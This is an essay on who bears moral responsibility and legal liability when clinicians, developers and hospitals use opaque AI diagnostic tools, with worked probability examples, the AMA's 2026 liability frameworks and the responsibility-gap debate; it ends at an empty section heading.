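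Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 do not. The system flags 950 of the 1,000, and the clinician wrongly judges a fifth of those 950, or 190, to be free of the disease. The system also wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000, and the clinician correctly judges nine-tenths of those, or 810, to be free of it. So the system flags 1,000 patients whom the clinician judges to be free of the disease, and 190 of them, or 19 per cent, have it. The same steps give the percentages for the other combinations.

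| System | Clinician | Disease present | Disease absent | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 760 | 90 | 89% |
| Yes | No | 190 | 810 | 19% |
| No | Yes | 40 | 810 | 5% |
| No | No | 10 | 7,290 | 0.1% |

The system misses far fewer cases than the clinician does, but when it flags a patient she thinks is free of the disease, she is right about four times in five. This is mainly because the disease is uncommon, so there are many healthy people the system can flag by mistake. Her disagreement is therefore useful evidence, even though the system is better at diagnosis. But if she dismissed every flag she disagreed with, she would send away 190 people with the disease.

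Now suppose she examines the patient and finds a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5, which means the sign is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. For example, it might appear in half of those with the disease and a tenth of those without. Then 95 of the 190 patients with the disease will have the sign, and so will 81 of the 810 without the disease. Of the 176 patients with the sign, 95 have the disease, so the chance of disease rises from 19 to 54 per cent.

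Raising the chance from 19 to 54 per cent is correct only if the sign is new evidence. If the system had already used the sign from the record, its yes would reflect it, and she would be counting the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, where the system flags only patients who have the sign, all 1,000 patients in that row have it and the chance stays at 19 per cent. Likewise, if the sign had already influenced her own reading when she said no, she can't use it again to correct that reading.

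Whether this matters depends on the treatment. Suppose it does three times as much good to a patient with the disease as it does harm to a patient without it. Treating four people, one of whom has the disease, would do as much harm as good, so she should treat when the chance is above 25 per cent. At 19 per cent she should hold off, perhaps while she orders another test, and at 54 per cent she should treat. The right decision depends on whether the system had already used the sign. She can't find that out by examining the patient more carefully, but the developer could tell her by listing the inputs.

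A bad result is therefore poor evidence that the clinician reasoned badly. If she has no further sign to go on, holds off at 19 per cent and the patient turns out to be one of the 190, her decision was sound even though the patient was harmed. She should have to account for that decision, and she can do so by giving the figures. A colleague who dismissed the same flag without asking how accurate the system was would deserve criticism, even though his patient fared no worse. If she treats someone needlessly because she counted the sign twice, her share of the blame depends on whether the instructions listed the sign as an input and whether she had a fair chance to read them.

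The assumption that their errors are independent may also be wrong. In the table, she repeats 90 of the system's 900 false alarms. Suppose the same harmless features lead both to false alarms, so that she repeats 450. Her accuracy and the system's are unchanged, but only 450 healthy patients fall into the row where the system's answer is yes and hers is no. The chance of disease in that row is 190 out of 640, or 30 per cent, and she should treat. So she could know the accuracy of both and still get the decision wrong. Somebody has to compare the two on the same patients, and a clinician can't do that between appointments.

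### Treatments that nobody can explain

Critics of opaque systems may be holding software to a stricter standard than doctors apply to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilizes mood. They prescribed both because they had evidence that the drugs helped. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons treated breast cancer for decades by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Perhaps evidence of good results can also justify following a system's advice, even if nobody fully understands how the system produced it.

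The clinician's judgement is not very transparent either, and she may trust it too much. London says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods, which base predictions on statistics about past cases. A doctor's feeling that the system must be wrong should not count for much unless somebody has checked how often such feelings are right.

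The reply is a good defence of using opaque systems, but it does not show that the clinician can tell when one has made a mistake. If anything, it implies that she can't, and that patients may be better off with the system anyway. That ought to make people slower to blame her. Nobody thinks a psychiatrist did wrong merely because lithium, properly prescribed and monitored, failed to help a particular patient.

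A drug's track record is also easier to rely on than a program's, because next year's lithium will be the same substance, whereas next year's version of the program may give different answers. And a track record covers only the use that somebody tested. Tests on old hospital records would have shown that the pneumonia model was accurate, but not that using it to decide whom to send home was dangerous.

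### Trust based on a record

Durán and Jongsma develop the appeal to results into a theory of when a doctor may believe an opaque system, which they call computational reliabilism. Roughly, she is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, even if she cannot follow the calculation. The evidence that the process is reliable can come from outside the algorithm.

They support this with an argument against relying on explanations. Suppose a skin cancer program is opaque, and its developer adds a second program that reports which features of a mole mattered to the diagnosis, such as its size, shape and colour. The doctor needs a reason to believe that this report describes what the first program did, and the second program may itself leave out relevant variables or group cases in a biased way. If she needs a third program to explain the second, she also needs a reason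 to believe the third.

This is a strong objection to taking an explanation on trust, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. Somebody can also test a program that gives explanations, for instance by changing the feature it identifies as decisive and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Durán and Jongsma could hardly object to such a test, since they accept reliability as a reason to believe the diagnosis. An explanation from a program with a good record might then be worth having, even if nobody could follow every step that produced it.

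Durán and Jongsma's theory is about belief, and they say that justified belief is not enough to justify acting. The doctor still has to deliberate about what would be desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the argument compelling but "still see reasons for fear". They concentrate on the gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that several commentators shared two worries, one about reliabilism as an alternative to transparency and the other about the claim that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

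The disagreement is clearer if we separate judging a tool's record from judging a single output. In the worked example, the record shows that 190 of every 1,000 patients in the disputed row have the disease, but not whether the patient in the room is one of them. A doctor who knows the record perfectly can decide well across many patients and still be unable to tell whether a particular yes from the tool is a mistake.

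If the developer reports accuracy separately for small bleeds, or for people who take beta blockers, the figures come closer to describing the clinician's patient. But they still describe a group, and each subdivision leaves fewer past cases to count, so the figures become less certain. To assess the advice for him any further, she needs evidence that the system did not have, or some account of what it relied on in his case.

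*Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* accepts that doctors do not need to understand every recommendation. Since the rise of evidence-based medicine, it says, they have cared more about whether a treatment works than why. But an explanation can help a doctor notice that her patient belongs to a group for which the recommendation is unsafe. The essay also cites Amann and colleagues, who argue that a developer who could provide an explanation but doesn't is deliberately weakening the doctor's ability to catch errors. That seems right if the explanation is accurate, even when the developer's system has an excellent record.

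### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would solve this problem by replacing black boxes with interpretable models in medicine and other sensitive fields. With a points score or a short list of weighted factors, the doctor can see what counted. The asthma case supports her approach. The researchers who reported it preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight on asthma. Any doctor who read that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia would have been suspicious.

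Smith and colleagues admit that their objection "will have less bite" if systems can be both transparent and understandable to clinicians, but they doubt that this will happen. As systems become more complex, a full explanation becomes longer, and beyond some point a clinician can no longer absorb it and is no better off than if the developer had withheld it. This does not count against simple models that are good enough for the job, such as the stroke score.

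The harder question is how much less accurate a readable model would be. If the only readable version of the system in the worked example had a sensitivity of 85 per cent, it would miss 150 of the 1,000 patients with the disease, whereas the opaque version misses 50. The readable version might still be worthwhile if the clinician could use what she read to identify more than 100 of the missed patients, or to avoid enough needless treatment. The combined accuracy of the clinician and the system is what matters to patients, and a test of the system alone does not measure it. Scans pose a further difficulty, because the inputs are thousands of pixels and no doctor can judge how much weight a given pixel should have.

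Developers often compromise by keeping the opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input raised or lowered a particular output. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these methods simplify the model they describe, can be unstable or unfaithful to it, and may give clinicians a false sense of security. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that such explanations do not establish a biological mechanism or a cause, and that they may increase, decrease or fail to alter clinicians' trust. Experiments are needed to show whether they help anybody catch a wrong answer.

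### What she can tell the patient afterwards

A clinician may also need an explanation after a patient is harmed, when she has to account for what she did. Ibrahim and Hudson connect this with the British duty of candour, which requires healthcare organisations to tell patients the known facts after a serious safety incident and to apologise. In their sepsis case, the staff can tell the patient that the system rated her as low-risk and that they delayed a senior review, but not why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, because the company that sold it refuses to disclose how the model works.

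Doctors often don't know why something went wrong, and the duty of candour doesn't require them to. Ibrahim and Hudson separate this ordinary uncertainty from what they call structural opacity. In ordinary uncertainty, people can still question those involved and examine how they reached the decision, even if the cause remains unknown. The design of a structurally opaque system prevents that inquiry. An adequate explanation, in their view, would include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's reliability for patients of that kind. They do not expect clinicians to explain the mathematics.

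They argue for a presumption against opaque systems in high-risk care when such systems would foreseeably prevent clinicians from justifying their decisions to patients. The demand for explanation should increase with the risk, so a program that predicts missed appointments needs very little explanation. They also allow that an opaque system may sometimes bring worthwhile benefits, which suggests that good enough results could overcome the presumption.

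It should be possible to overcome this objection. Most patients would prefer a system that nobody can explain if it gave them a better chance of survival than one that can be explained. Ibrahim and Hudson answer that medicine also depends on accountability, autonomy and trust, and that human decisions, however imperfect, can be questioned. But a doctor questioned a month later may give reasons that she constructed afterwards, so her answers are not always a faithful record either. Their case is more persuasive when an explanation would prevent another injury. For example, a hospital that learned how much the model depended on heart rate could warn its staff the same day about beta blockers, which lower heart rate.

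The company's refusal to disclose trade secrets is a separate matter from the limits of human understanding. A clinician cannot fairly be blamed for failing to explain something that the company knows but will not tell her.

### Whether the output suits this patient

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* addresses the problem with the idea of "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person who is formally able to intervene. It argues that developers and hospitals can settle in advance whether a system is safe to operate, but only the clinician can settle, with the patient, whether its use is appropriate for that patient. If the system is accurate, she has a duty to consult it but need not let its output replace her judgement.

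The paper sets five conditions for this control. Clinical judgement must take priority over the output, and the workflow must not force the clinician to accept it. She must be able to trace and, as far as possible, explain the advice. Patients must know that AI is involved, and she must be free to choose among the available tools. The workflow condition matters because software can discourage disagreement while formally allowing it, for example by moving on automatically when a radiologist accepts a finding but requiring a written justification when she rejects one.

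The clinician needs to know different things about different tools. For software that analyses images, the minimum according to the paper is its tested performance, its known failures and the populations in its training data. For a system that recommends treatment, she needs to know which variables it estimated and the assumptions behind its recommendation. A predicted benefit may depend, for example, on the patient taking every tablet, and a doctor who knows that this patient won't can adjust the figure. For software that writes summaries, she needs to know what it may have left out or reworded.

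These demands are sensible, and most of them fall on someone other than the clinician. They also leave much of the critics' objection unanswered. For image analysis, where the models are often least transparent, the minimum requirement is a detailed record, with no explanation of the particular output. The clinician can use the record to recognise a patient it does not cover. But if the patient is exactly the kind the developer tested, she still can't tell whether a particular flag is false.

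### Asking another doctor

The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a practical way to handle disagreements between a physician and a decision-support system. As Luxton (2022) summarises it in *AI decision-support*, the system gives the physician a second opinion, and if the two conflict, another physician gives a third. A human still makes the decision. Nobody has to look inside the system, and the first physician does not have to resolve the conflict by guessing.

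The worked example shows how much a third reader could help with the 1,000 patients for whom the system reports the disease and the clinician does not. If he is as accurate as she is and makes independent errors, he will report the disease in 152 of the 190 patients who have it and 81 of the 810 who do not. The chance of disease is then 65 per cent if he reports it and 5 per cent if he does not. Both figures are far from the 25 per cent at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

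If the clinic goes with the majority in every disagreement, it will miss 56 of the 1,000 patients with the disease and wrongly diagnose 252 of the 9,000 without it. The clinician alone would miss 200 and wrongly diagnose 900. The system alone would miss 50 and wrongly diagnose 900. Following the majority therefore catches nearly as many cases as the system alone, with fewer than a third of the false alarms. It requires a third opinion for 1,850 of the 10,000 patients, or nearly one in five.

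These figures are too optimistic, because two doctors with similar training tend to overlook similar things. A bleed too small for one radiologist to notice may well escape another. Suppose the third reader misses 60 per cent of the cases that she missed, where the independent reader missed 20 per cent. If he finds no disease, the chance that the patient has it would then be 14 per cent instead of 5. The proposal also doesn't help when the clinician and the system agree and are both wrong, since nobody then asks for a third opinion. And a patient who may need t-PA can't wait long for one.

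People who use or might encounter these systems disagree about whether the output is an opinion. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study with patients, one participant insisted that a second opinion must come from another doctor or scientist who examines the data. To this participant, the system's output was just more data, like a reading from a heart monitor. Some other participants were happy to call the output a second opinion. The clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described turning to AI when they were unsure about a possible melanoma, much as they would turn to a colleague. They differed over whether the AI was like a more expert colleague, an equal or a somewhat junior one.

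In the doctoral dissertation *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) rejects all three ranks and calls the system an "epistemic nudge". If this means that a clinician should think again when the system disagrees with her, it is reasonable advice, but she still has to know how much weight to give the disagreement. In Stockholm, when the reader thought a scan was clear, a flag from the best product was far more likely to be right than a flag from one of its competitors. A radiologist who asked for a third opinion on every such flag from that competitor would interrupt her colleagues about 25 or 30 times for each bleed she found, and they might start to answer less carefully.

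## The case that developers and hospitals must answer too

The radiologist didn't train the software that flagged the scan, and she probably had little say in whether the hospital bought it. Smith and colleagues argue that the people who make these choices should answer for them. They first argue that a developer owes the patient something. They then apply to developers the same two conditions for blame that they apply to clinicians, which are freedom to act otherwise and foreseeable consequences.

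### The duty-of-care argument

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A developer builds and sells its system in order to influence how clinicians treat patients.
2. Anyone who sets out to influence a patient's care owes that patient a duty of care similar to a clinician's.
3. Nobody forces the developer to make systems for clinical use.
4. The developer can foresee that the system will sometimes give harmful advice, and that a clinician will sometimes follow it without realising.
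5. So when such advice harms a patient, the developer shares the blame.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Someone who writes a cardiology textbook also wants to influence how doctors treat patients, but few people would say she owes each of those patients what their own doctor owes them. A defender could reply that a decision support system uses a particular patient's data to give advice about that patient, which brings the developer much closer to the patient than a textbook author. Even so, a developer doesn't have to come in at night when the patient gets worse. It has a narrower duty than a clinician, which is to build the system carefully, test it on the kinds of patients it will be used for, and tell users what the tests found.

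A duty that narrow doesn't depend on the premise about influence. Smith and colleagues also appeal to nonmaleficence, the obligation not to harm others, which applies to a company that makes ladders as much as to one that makes diagnostic software. This strengthens the argument, because the developer can't escape it by insisting that its product only informs the doctor. Supplying false information can also harm people if the supplier knows they will act on it.

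The fourth premise also needs care, because a developer can't predict which outputs will be wrong, or it would correct them. Smith and colleagues call the errors "foreseeably unforeseeable", because the developer knows there will be some but not what they will be. But knowing in general that errors will happen isn't enough to make the developer blameworthy, just as knowing about the side effects listed on a drug's label isn't enough to make its manufacturer blameworthy.

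Smith and colleagues fill this gap by explaining what the duty involves. The developer has to think about what could go wrong in a real clinic, try to prevent it, and explain why any remaining risks were not addressed. They accept that a developer who does this may well escape liability for a harm that it foresaw. A developer that did not foresee the harm is to blame only if a reasonable and diligent developer would have foreseen it. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the fifth step suggests. A developer is to blame for harms that it should have foreseen and did too little to prevent, and a careful developer whose software misses a tiny bleed may have done nothing wrong.

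The easiest precaution is a warning that the output may be wrong and that the clinician should check it. Smith and colleagues think such a warning shifts some, but not all, of the responsibility to her, because the developer can foresee that clinicians will fail to catch some errors. They would still blame a clinician who acted recklessly or followed an obviously dangerous recommendation. But they find it unfair to tell her to check the system's work while selling it as able to find things she can't.

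How much responsibility a developer's warning shifts to a radiologist presumably depends on its content. "Results may be inaccurate" gives her nothing to act on. If the developer warns that it never tested the product on people who have had brain surgery, she knows when to disregard its output. If she relies on it for such a patient anyway, much more of the fault is hers.

Smith and colleagues apply their argument to the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They think that if a hospital had used it and a clinician had sent one of these patients home, both the clinician and the developer could plausibly have been to blame. The clinician should have known better, although Smith and colleagues concede that someone might make this mistake during a busy winter on an overstretched ward. The developer would have had no such excuse, since it had plenty of time to ask why the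 records showed patients with asthma doing so well.

It is less obvious who "the developer" is. Smith and colleagues consider regulating the company's staff as individual professionals, with disciplinary hearings like those for doctors, but they think it would be nearly impossible to establish which technologist contributed which part of a harmful recommendation. They prefer to hold the company responsible as a group. This seems right even when the individual can be found. In the beta blocker case, an investigator could probably identify the engineer who misread the drug lists, but blaming him alone would excuse whoever decided not to test his code against real prescriptions.

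### What each party could foresee and control

Smith and colleagues focus on developers and say little about hospitals, although they want clinical institutions to share the responsibility. Hospital responsibility is easier to justify because a hospital owes its patients a duty of care, which can be established without an argument about influence.

A hospital's decisions can also matter more than those of any one radiologist. A hospital that bought the weakest of the Stockholm products instead of the best would have 14 fewer chances to catch a missed bleed in about 3,900 scans, and more than twice as many false alarms. However careful its radiologists were, they could not change how well the product performed. But the hospital could discover the difference before buying, by running the products on its own old scans.

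In the case of the missed bleed, the three parties knew different things and had different options:

| Party | Could foresee | Could control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which bleeds the software tends to miss and what sets off false alarms | The training scans, the threshold for a flag, and what it tells buyers |
| Hospital | How the product performs on its own patients, and how workload affects checking | Which product it buys, whether staff must use it, and how soon a second reader is available |
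| Radiologist | That this flagged scan may contain a bleed she has missed | Whether she looks again, asks a colleague, or tells the emergency doctor about the flag |

The developer hears from many hospitals, so it may notice a pattern that a single radiologist would put down to bad luck. It has much less control over how hospitals use the product. If a hospital uses software made for adults on children, against clear instructions, most of the fault is the hospital's. The radiologist knows least about the software, but she is the only one of the three who can still do something for this patient. Even if she can't see a bleed, she can tell the emergency doctor that the software flagged one, so he can ask for another reading before he gives t-PA.

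The software was right in this case, so the argument about faulty outputs doesn't apply directly. The developer would have to answer for something else, such as past false alarms that had led the radiologist to ignore its flags. The hospital's responsibility depends on facts that the case leaves out. If it had tested the product, told its radiologists that the flags were often right and kept a senior colleague on call, she would be hard to excuse. If it had bought the product untested and left her alone with far more scans than anyone could read properly, much of the blame would shift to the managers who arranged her shift.

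### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure that others helped to cause. The operator shields the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the full force of a crash. Smith and colleagues think clinicians are in this position, because a developer whose product only makes recommendations can always say that the doctor made the decision.

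In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) instead compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from the rest of a machine. They argue that a clinician can similarly absorb the legal liability for a system's recommendation, even though she had no part in producing it and can't fully understand it. Tom Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".

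Their explanation is mostly about which lawsuits are worth bringing. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer can afford to pay. So a patient's lawyer may pursue the doctor without believing that she was most at fault. If she then tries to recover some of the money from the developer, she faces the same difficulty proving a defect, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

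The terms overlap, but a clinician can be a moral crumple zone without being a liability sink, or the reverse. If a hospital's internal inquiry blames a radiologist for an error that came mainly from the software, and the patient never sues, the radiologist is a moral crumple zone because the inquiry misplaced the blame, but she bears no liability. If a court instead finds her negligent while everyone involved, including the patient, privately thinks the developer was more at fault, she is a liability sink, although hardly anyone has misjudged her morally. Better inquiries might help in the first case, but the second would need a change in the law or the contracts.

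Both terms also assume that the person had little control, and somebody has to show that in each case. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician with a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions switched off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver no real chance to act. A radiologist usually has at least a few minutes. If she uses none of that time to consider the flag, a developer's involvement doesn't by itself make her a liability sink.

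Lawton and colleagues would redesign the systems so that clinicians do more than accept or reject a recommendation. For a patient with diabetes, a system might predict the results of each possible treatment, including the risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss whether to start insulin. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they had really made, while the developer could answer for defective information as the maker of a medical device.

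This is a sensible division of labour, and it gives the patient's wishes a proper place in the decision. But it doesn't help the doctor spot a wrong prediction, so the design would be fair to her only if the developer answered for the figures it supplied.

### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association, which lobbies for US physicians, released a framework on 13 October 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it would have healthcare providers establish what a system does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable for the results. It would base accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

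This is close to the test Smith and colleagues use. Authority and control correspond roughly to the freedom to act otherwise, and knowledge of the risks to foreseeability. The framework is not binding, but KFF, a health policy organisation, reports in its bulletin *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) that the Association intends the framework's questions to guide its own work on liability, licensing and regulation.

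At the end of October the AMA followed this with a framework on liability, which gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to protect patients from a system's harms when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. In such a clause, a hospital might promise to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues. The hospital could therefore pay for a defect it had no part in creating, regardless of whom a court considered at fault.

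The Association's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describe what it wants from legislators:

- **Developers and vendors** would be liable when a defective product harms a patient. They would also have to carry adequate insurance and disclose the product's limitations and performance.
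- **Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors** would be responsible for harmful errors when the use of a particular product was compulsory.
- **Physicians** would have legal protection if a product injured a patient although they had used it as intended. They would also have protection if they chose not to use a tool or declined to follow its advice.

The first two demands follow fairly well from the October principle. A hospital that makes a product compulsory has taken a decision away from its doctors and should answer for doing so. The Association gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to verify. It is reasonable to expect the people who connected the system to the laboratory to answer for the missing results.

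The protection for physicians is harder to assess, because much depends on how legislators write it. The radiologist declined to follow a correct flag. If the law provided only that ignoring a system's advice is not negligent in itself, she would still have to answer for misreading the scan, and that seems fair. If it protected her from any claim arising from her rejection of the flag, it would excuse a decision she controlled. The October principle would not support that, since she had the scan in front of her and could have asked for help.

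The AMA has an interest in who is held liable, because its members gain if patients sue somebody else. Its 2025 position on the federal government's AI plans described liability as still a top issue for physicians. Hospitals and device makers are no more neutral. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the American regulator to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA may still be right, but its interest is a reason to pay more attention to the October principle, which could count against a physician, than to the November list, which was written to protect physicians.

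Some of the AMA's other requests would make physicians better able to answer for their decisions. It has also adopted a policy of working with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for how decision support systems show their evidence and explain their advice. If developers met such standards, a physician would have less excuse for following bad advice. A California law requires health facilities to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use these tools.

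### Replies in defence of the developer

Developers can point out that they never see the patient and can't control what happens in the clinic. Smith and colleagues accept that the developer is absent from the bedside but deny that this should shield it from responsibility for errors that come directly from its system, especially when it sold the system as able to do things that clinicians can't. Their argument covers defects in the product, but not misuse that the developer clearly warned against and had no practical way to prevent.

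Some developers try to settle who is responsible by contract. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A licence can affect who pays, but it matters less to who is to blame, because the patient never signed it. If a developer knew that its software missed a dangerous heart condition and kept quiet, it wronged the patient, whatever the hospital had agreed to.

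At least one developer says it accepts liability. Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret the images. The company's founder, Michael Abramoff, says that developers of autonomous systems should be accountable and liable for the output, and that his company has worked on that basis for years. This is the company's own account, in a statement that also promotes its product, but it suggests that a developer can accept this liability and stay in business, at least for one narrow task.

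It also makes the position of other developers look odd. Suppose a company sold similar software but required a doctor to click "confirm" before the result went into the record. The software would be just as accurate, and a busy doctor might add almost nothing, but the company could say that she had made the decision. Lawton and colleagues point out that developers already have a commercial reason to present a system as support, because it can then reach the market more quickly and cheaply. The click shouldn't transfer responsibility to the doctor unless it gives her a real chance to catch an error.

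Another worry is that shared responsibility will make clinicians careless. A radiologist who expects the developer to take part of the blame may spend less time on the scan. Smith and colleagues reply that they don't want clinicians to be able to blame the system whenever something goes wrong. Under their proposal, each party answers for its own actions, so a clinician who didn't look at the scan properly would still be accountable for that. The parties agree on the criteria for reviewing incidents before they introduce the system.

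They also argue that the present arrangement makes care less safe. A developer that expects clinicians to take the blame has less reason to improve its product beyond what is needed to sell it. A clinician who must answer for errors she can't detect may protect herself by refusing to use the system. These are predictions about behaviour, like the worry about careless radiologists, and only evidence from clinicians at work can show which effect is larger.

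Compensation from a hospital doesn't remove the clinician's legal fault, though others might say it solves the problem because the employer usually pays and the patient is compensated either way. Hospitals pay through vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. As Lawton and colleagues explain, the patient must first establish the clinician's negligence, so the court still finds the clinician negligent even if the hospital covers the whole bill.

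Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as possible "second victims" of an accident, who may develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, or even die by suicide. Some cope by learning from what happened and changing how they work. That is much harder if nobody can tell them why the system gave its advice, and they may simply conclude that they should never use the system again.

Smith and colleagues suggest insurance that pools the risk between the parties. Lawton and colleagues say pooling might stop clinicians from becoming liability sinks, but in 2024 they noted that such schemes were still only proposals. A pool could pay the patient before anyone had proved that a particular doctor was negligent. But a developer that pays the same premium whatever happens has little reason to make its product safer. The insurer could instead base premiums on each product's record, so that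 the weakest of the Stockholm products would cost more to insure than the best. Developers would then have to let somebody collect the records.

Sharing liability might also be slower than suing one doctor. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard Law School professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. That is a good reason to pay the patient first and argue about the shares afterwards, but not to decide that the developer and the hospital did nothing wrong.

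### Whether sharing reduces the clinician's responsibility

Smith and colleagues are a little unclear about whether sharing responsibility reduces the clinician's own. They say that the developer's responsibility does not relieve the clinician of hers, which suggests that sharing makes more people responsible without making her less so. But they also write that the "proportion of responsibility" will vary between incidents, as if there were a fixed amount to divide.

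Compensation is a fixed amount, so if a patient is owed $1 million and the developer pays $400,000, the hospital and its insurer owe the remaining $600,000. But two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm. A radiologist who ignores a flag out of laziness is no less to blame if the developer turns out to have been hiding test results.

The developer's conduct can still reduce the clinician's blame if it affected what she could know or do. Suppose the developer hid test results showing that the software often missed small bleeds near the top of the brain. She gets a scan with no flag, looks at it carefully, sees nothing and reports it as clear, but there is a small bleed in that area. The developer is at fault for hiding results that might have made her look again. She is less to blame because she didn't know about the problem and had no way to find out, and that would be true even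 if nobody ever held the developer to account.

The radiologist would still have to explain her report to the patient. The patient is also entitled to an explanation from the hospital of why it relied on the software without testing it, and to one from the developer about the results it hid. If the radiologist can show that she read the scan with proper care, she has answered for her own decision and need not accept the blame for the hospital's or the developer's.

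## The case that responsibility spreads out or goes missing

Even if a developer tests its system carefully, a hospital checks it on its own patients, and a clinician weighs its advice sensibly, the advice could still be wrong and harm someone. Each of them could then justify what they did, and nobody would be to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if it seems that somebody ought to answer for the harm.

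### Matthias's argument for a gap

The best-known argument for such gaps comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with the usual rule that users answer for how they use a machine and manufacturers for its defects. The operating manual makes this fair, because it tells the user what the machine will do and so hands control of it to her. Machines that learn upset this arrangement because nobody can write a manual that says exactly what they will do. In premises, the argument is roughly this:

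1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise.
2. What a learning system does depends on the data it has learned from as well as on what its programmers wrote, so neither they nor its users can predict it in detail.
3. People who cannot predict what a system will do do not have enough control over it.
4. Learning systems will sometimes cause harm even though nobody made a mistake in building or using them.
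5. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms these systems cause.

Matthias thinks programmers lose control gradually. They can correct written rules but can only test a neural network. If the system keeps learning while people use it, the tests go out of date. Such a system learns partly by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer may suffer a good deal, but Matthias argues that the programmers made the safer choice and can't justly be blamed if users know the program's limits. He rejects the idea of having a pathologist check every result, because the program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and a clinic that had one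 wouldn't need it.

That reply is awkward for the tool view, which assumes that a clinician is there to reject the advice. The rest of the example is less convincing. The programmer knew there would be false alarms and chose how many to accept. He couldn't know which patients would get them, but he knew enough to be asked whether the number was reasonable. Matthias says that a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible because it is no guarantee against error. That may be true of one patient's false alarm, but the statistic does make someone responsible for deciding to use the program at that error rate.

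If the error rate was reasonable, nobody may be to blame, but that alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a NASA technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. To show that the lung cancer case is different, he needs to explain why someone ought to take the blame for it. The patient is owed a correction and an explanation, and perhaps money, but a clinic can give her all of these without finding anyone at fault.

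The second premise also applies more to systems that keep learning in use than to fixed versions, which a developer can test for as long as it likes. When a system does learn on patients, somebody chose to allow that and should have limited how far it could change.

### Tigard's denial

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Bleher and Braun report his view that moral responsibility takes several forms and that people are used to assigning it in complicated situations. His example is a pet owner who pays for damage she didn't directly control and may not have been able to foresee.

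The comparison works well against Matthias's paper as written, because he deals with moral responsibility and legal liability together. If a well-behaved dog suddenly bites a visitor, it seems fair for the owner to pay the medical bill. So liability without prediction and control is not always unjust.

Tigard's example of a dog that bites someone works less well for blame. The owner should apologise, explain what happened and keep the dog on a lead in future, but she has done nothing wrong if nothing in its past suggested that it would bite. Someone can therefore be accountable and liable for a harm that nobody is to blame for. Accountability and liability may be enough, since an injured patient mostly needs an explanation, compensation and some assurance that the harm won't happen again.

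A dog's owner can answer for what the dog does, and is usually easy to identify. A decision support system has a developer that trained it, a hospital that bought it and a clinician who used it, and any of them could plausibly be its "owner". Comparing the system to a dog therefore shows that somebody can be accountable for it, but not which of them is.

### Diffusion instead of a gap

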